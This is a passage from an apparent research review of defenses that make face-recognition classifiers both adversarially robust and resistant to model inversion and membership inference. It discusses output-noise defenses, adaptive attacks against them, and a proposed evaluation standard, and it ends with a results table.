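4. If another class has overtaken the original prediction, raise the original class's logit to match the new maximum.
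5. Scale the total change back if it exceeds a set limit, and repeat.
6. Convert the final logits to scores and return them.

Step 4 is meant to keep the predicted class the same, so a user who only wants the label still gets the same one. On FaceScrub images of 64 by 64 pixels, the classifier's accuracy stayed at 81.5 percent and the attacker's average squared pixel error rose from 0.0126 to 0.2453. Wen and colleagues' version of MID raised the error to only 0.0446 and cut accuracy to 55.6 percent, although they had to guess some of MID's settings.

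Most of the protection vanished when an attacker who knew the defense adversarially trained the inversion network. The error fell to 0.0271, about twice the undefended level. When the defender adversarially trained the stand-in as well, the error rose to 0.1657. Wen and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapted to this second defense.

This kind of noise could be added to an adversarially trained classifier without changing its weights or predicted labels. The classifier would remain robust and would be harder to invert with this one attack. But the noise is added after the classifier computes its output, so an attacker who has the weights can skip it. It would give no protection in Struppek and colleagues' example of a thief who takes a face-recognition model from a stolen phone.

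Keeping the weights secret is also hard. An attacker can query a service many times and train a copy on its answers, and Torp and colleagues cite a finding from 2022 that these attacks often work better against adversarially trained models. Noisy scores should make copying harder, but the labels stay correct, and some inversion attacks use only labels.

Output noise could also make a fragile classifier appear robust in tests, because attacks like Square use the returned scores to guide their search. Researchers should measure robust accuracy with the noise switched off.

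### What a joint claim has to report

A method claimed to provide both robustness and privacy needs to be tested for robust accuracy at a standard perturbation budget, such as 0.031 for images of this kind, using attacks that include at least one without gradients. At tiny budgets, a slight difference can be mistaken for success. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, BiDO leaks less than the undefended model and has higher robust accuracy at a budget of 0.0025 (10.3 percent against 5.4 percent), but both have zero robust accuracy at 0.031.

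To test resistance to inversion, the researcher should run several attacks with different losses and learning rates, include at least one that targets the defense, and report the strongest result for each model. At least two evaluators should then score the same reconstructions, ideally with human judges as a check. On FaceScrub, ordinary adversarial training would count as giving both robustness and privacy under the usual evaluator, but not under the robust one.

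A membership test is also necessary, because a defense that blurs a person's likeness may not hide which photographs were in the training set. The results should include how many members the attack finds at a very low false-positive rate. The comparison model should be as accurate on unaltered inputs as the defended model, which may require stopping its training early.

The table shows how far the existing tests go.

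| Method | Accuracy under attack, ε = 8/255 | Inversion attack | Membership protection | Ordinary accuracy, with and without the privacy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private, adversarially trained last layer (Bu and Zhang, CIFAR-10, b = 2) | 53.6%, gradient attack only | Not tested | Formal guarantee, no attack run | 90.5%, 93.4% |
| Private adversarial training (Thakkar and colleagues, CIFAR-10, b = 3) | 24.4% | Not tested | Threshold attack, 50.1% | 43.1%, 66.0% |
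| MIDRE (Smith and colleagues, FaceScrub, ResNet-152) | 0% | 77.4% and 57.4% by two evaluators | Not tested | 94.1%, 94.3% |
| Output noise (Wen and colleagues, FaceScrub) | Not tested | Black-box only, error about doubled after the attacker adapted | Not tested | 81.5%, 81.5% |

There are no inversion results for the differentially private models, and the models that do have them have not been shown to be robust. A useful next experiment would train four face classifiers, one for each combination of using or omitting adversarial training and random erasing, stop training each at the same ordinary accuracy, and run all of these tests on each.
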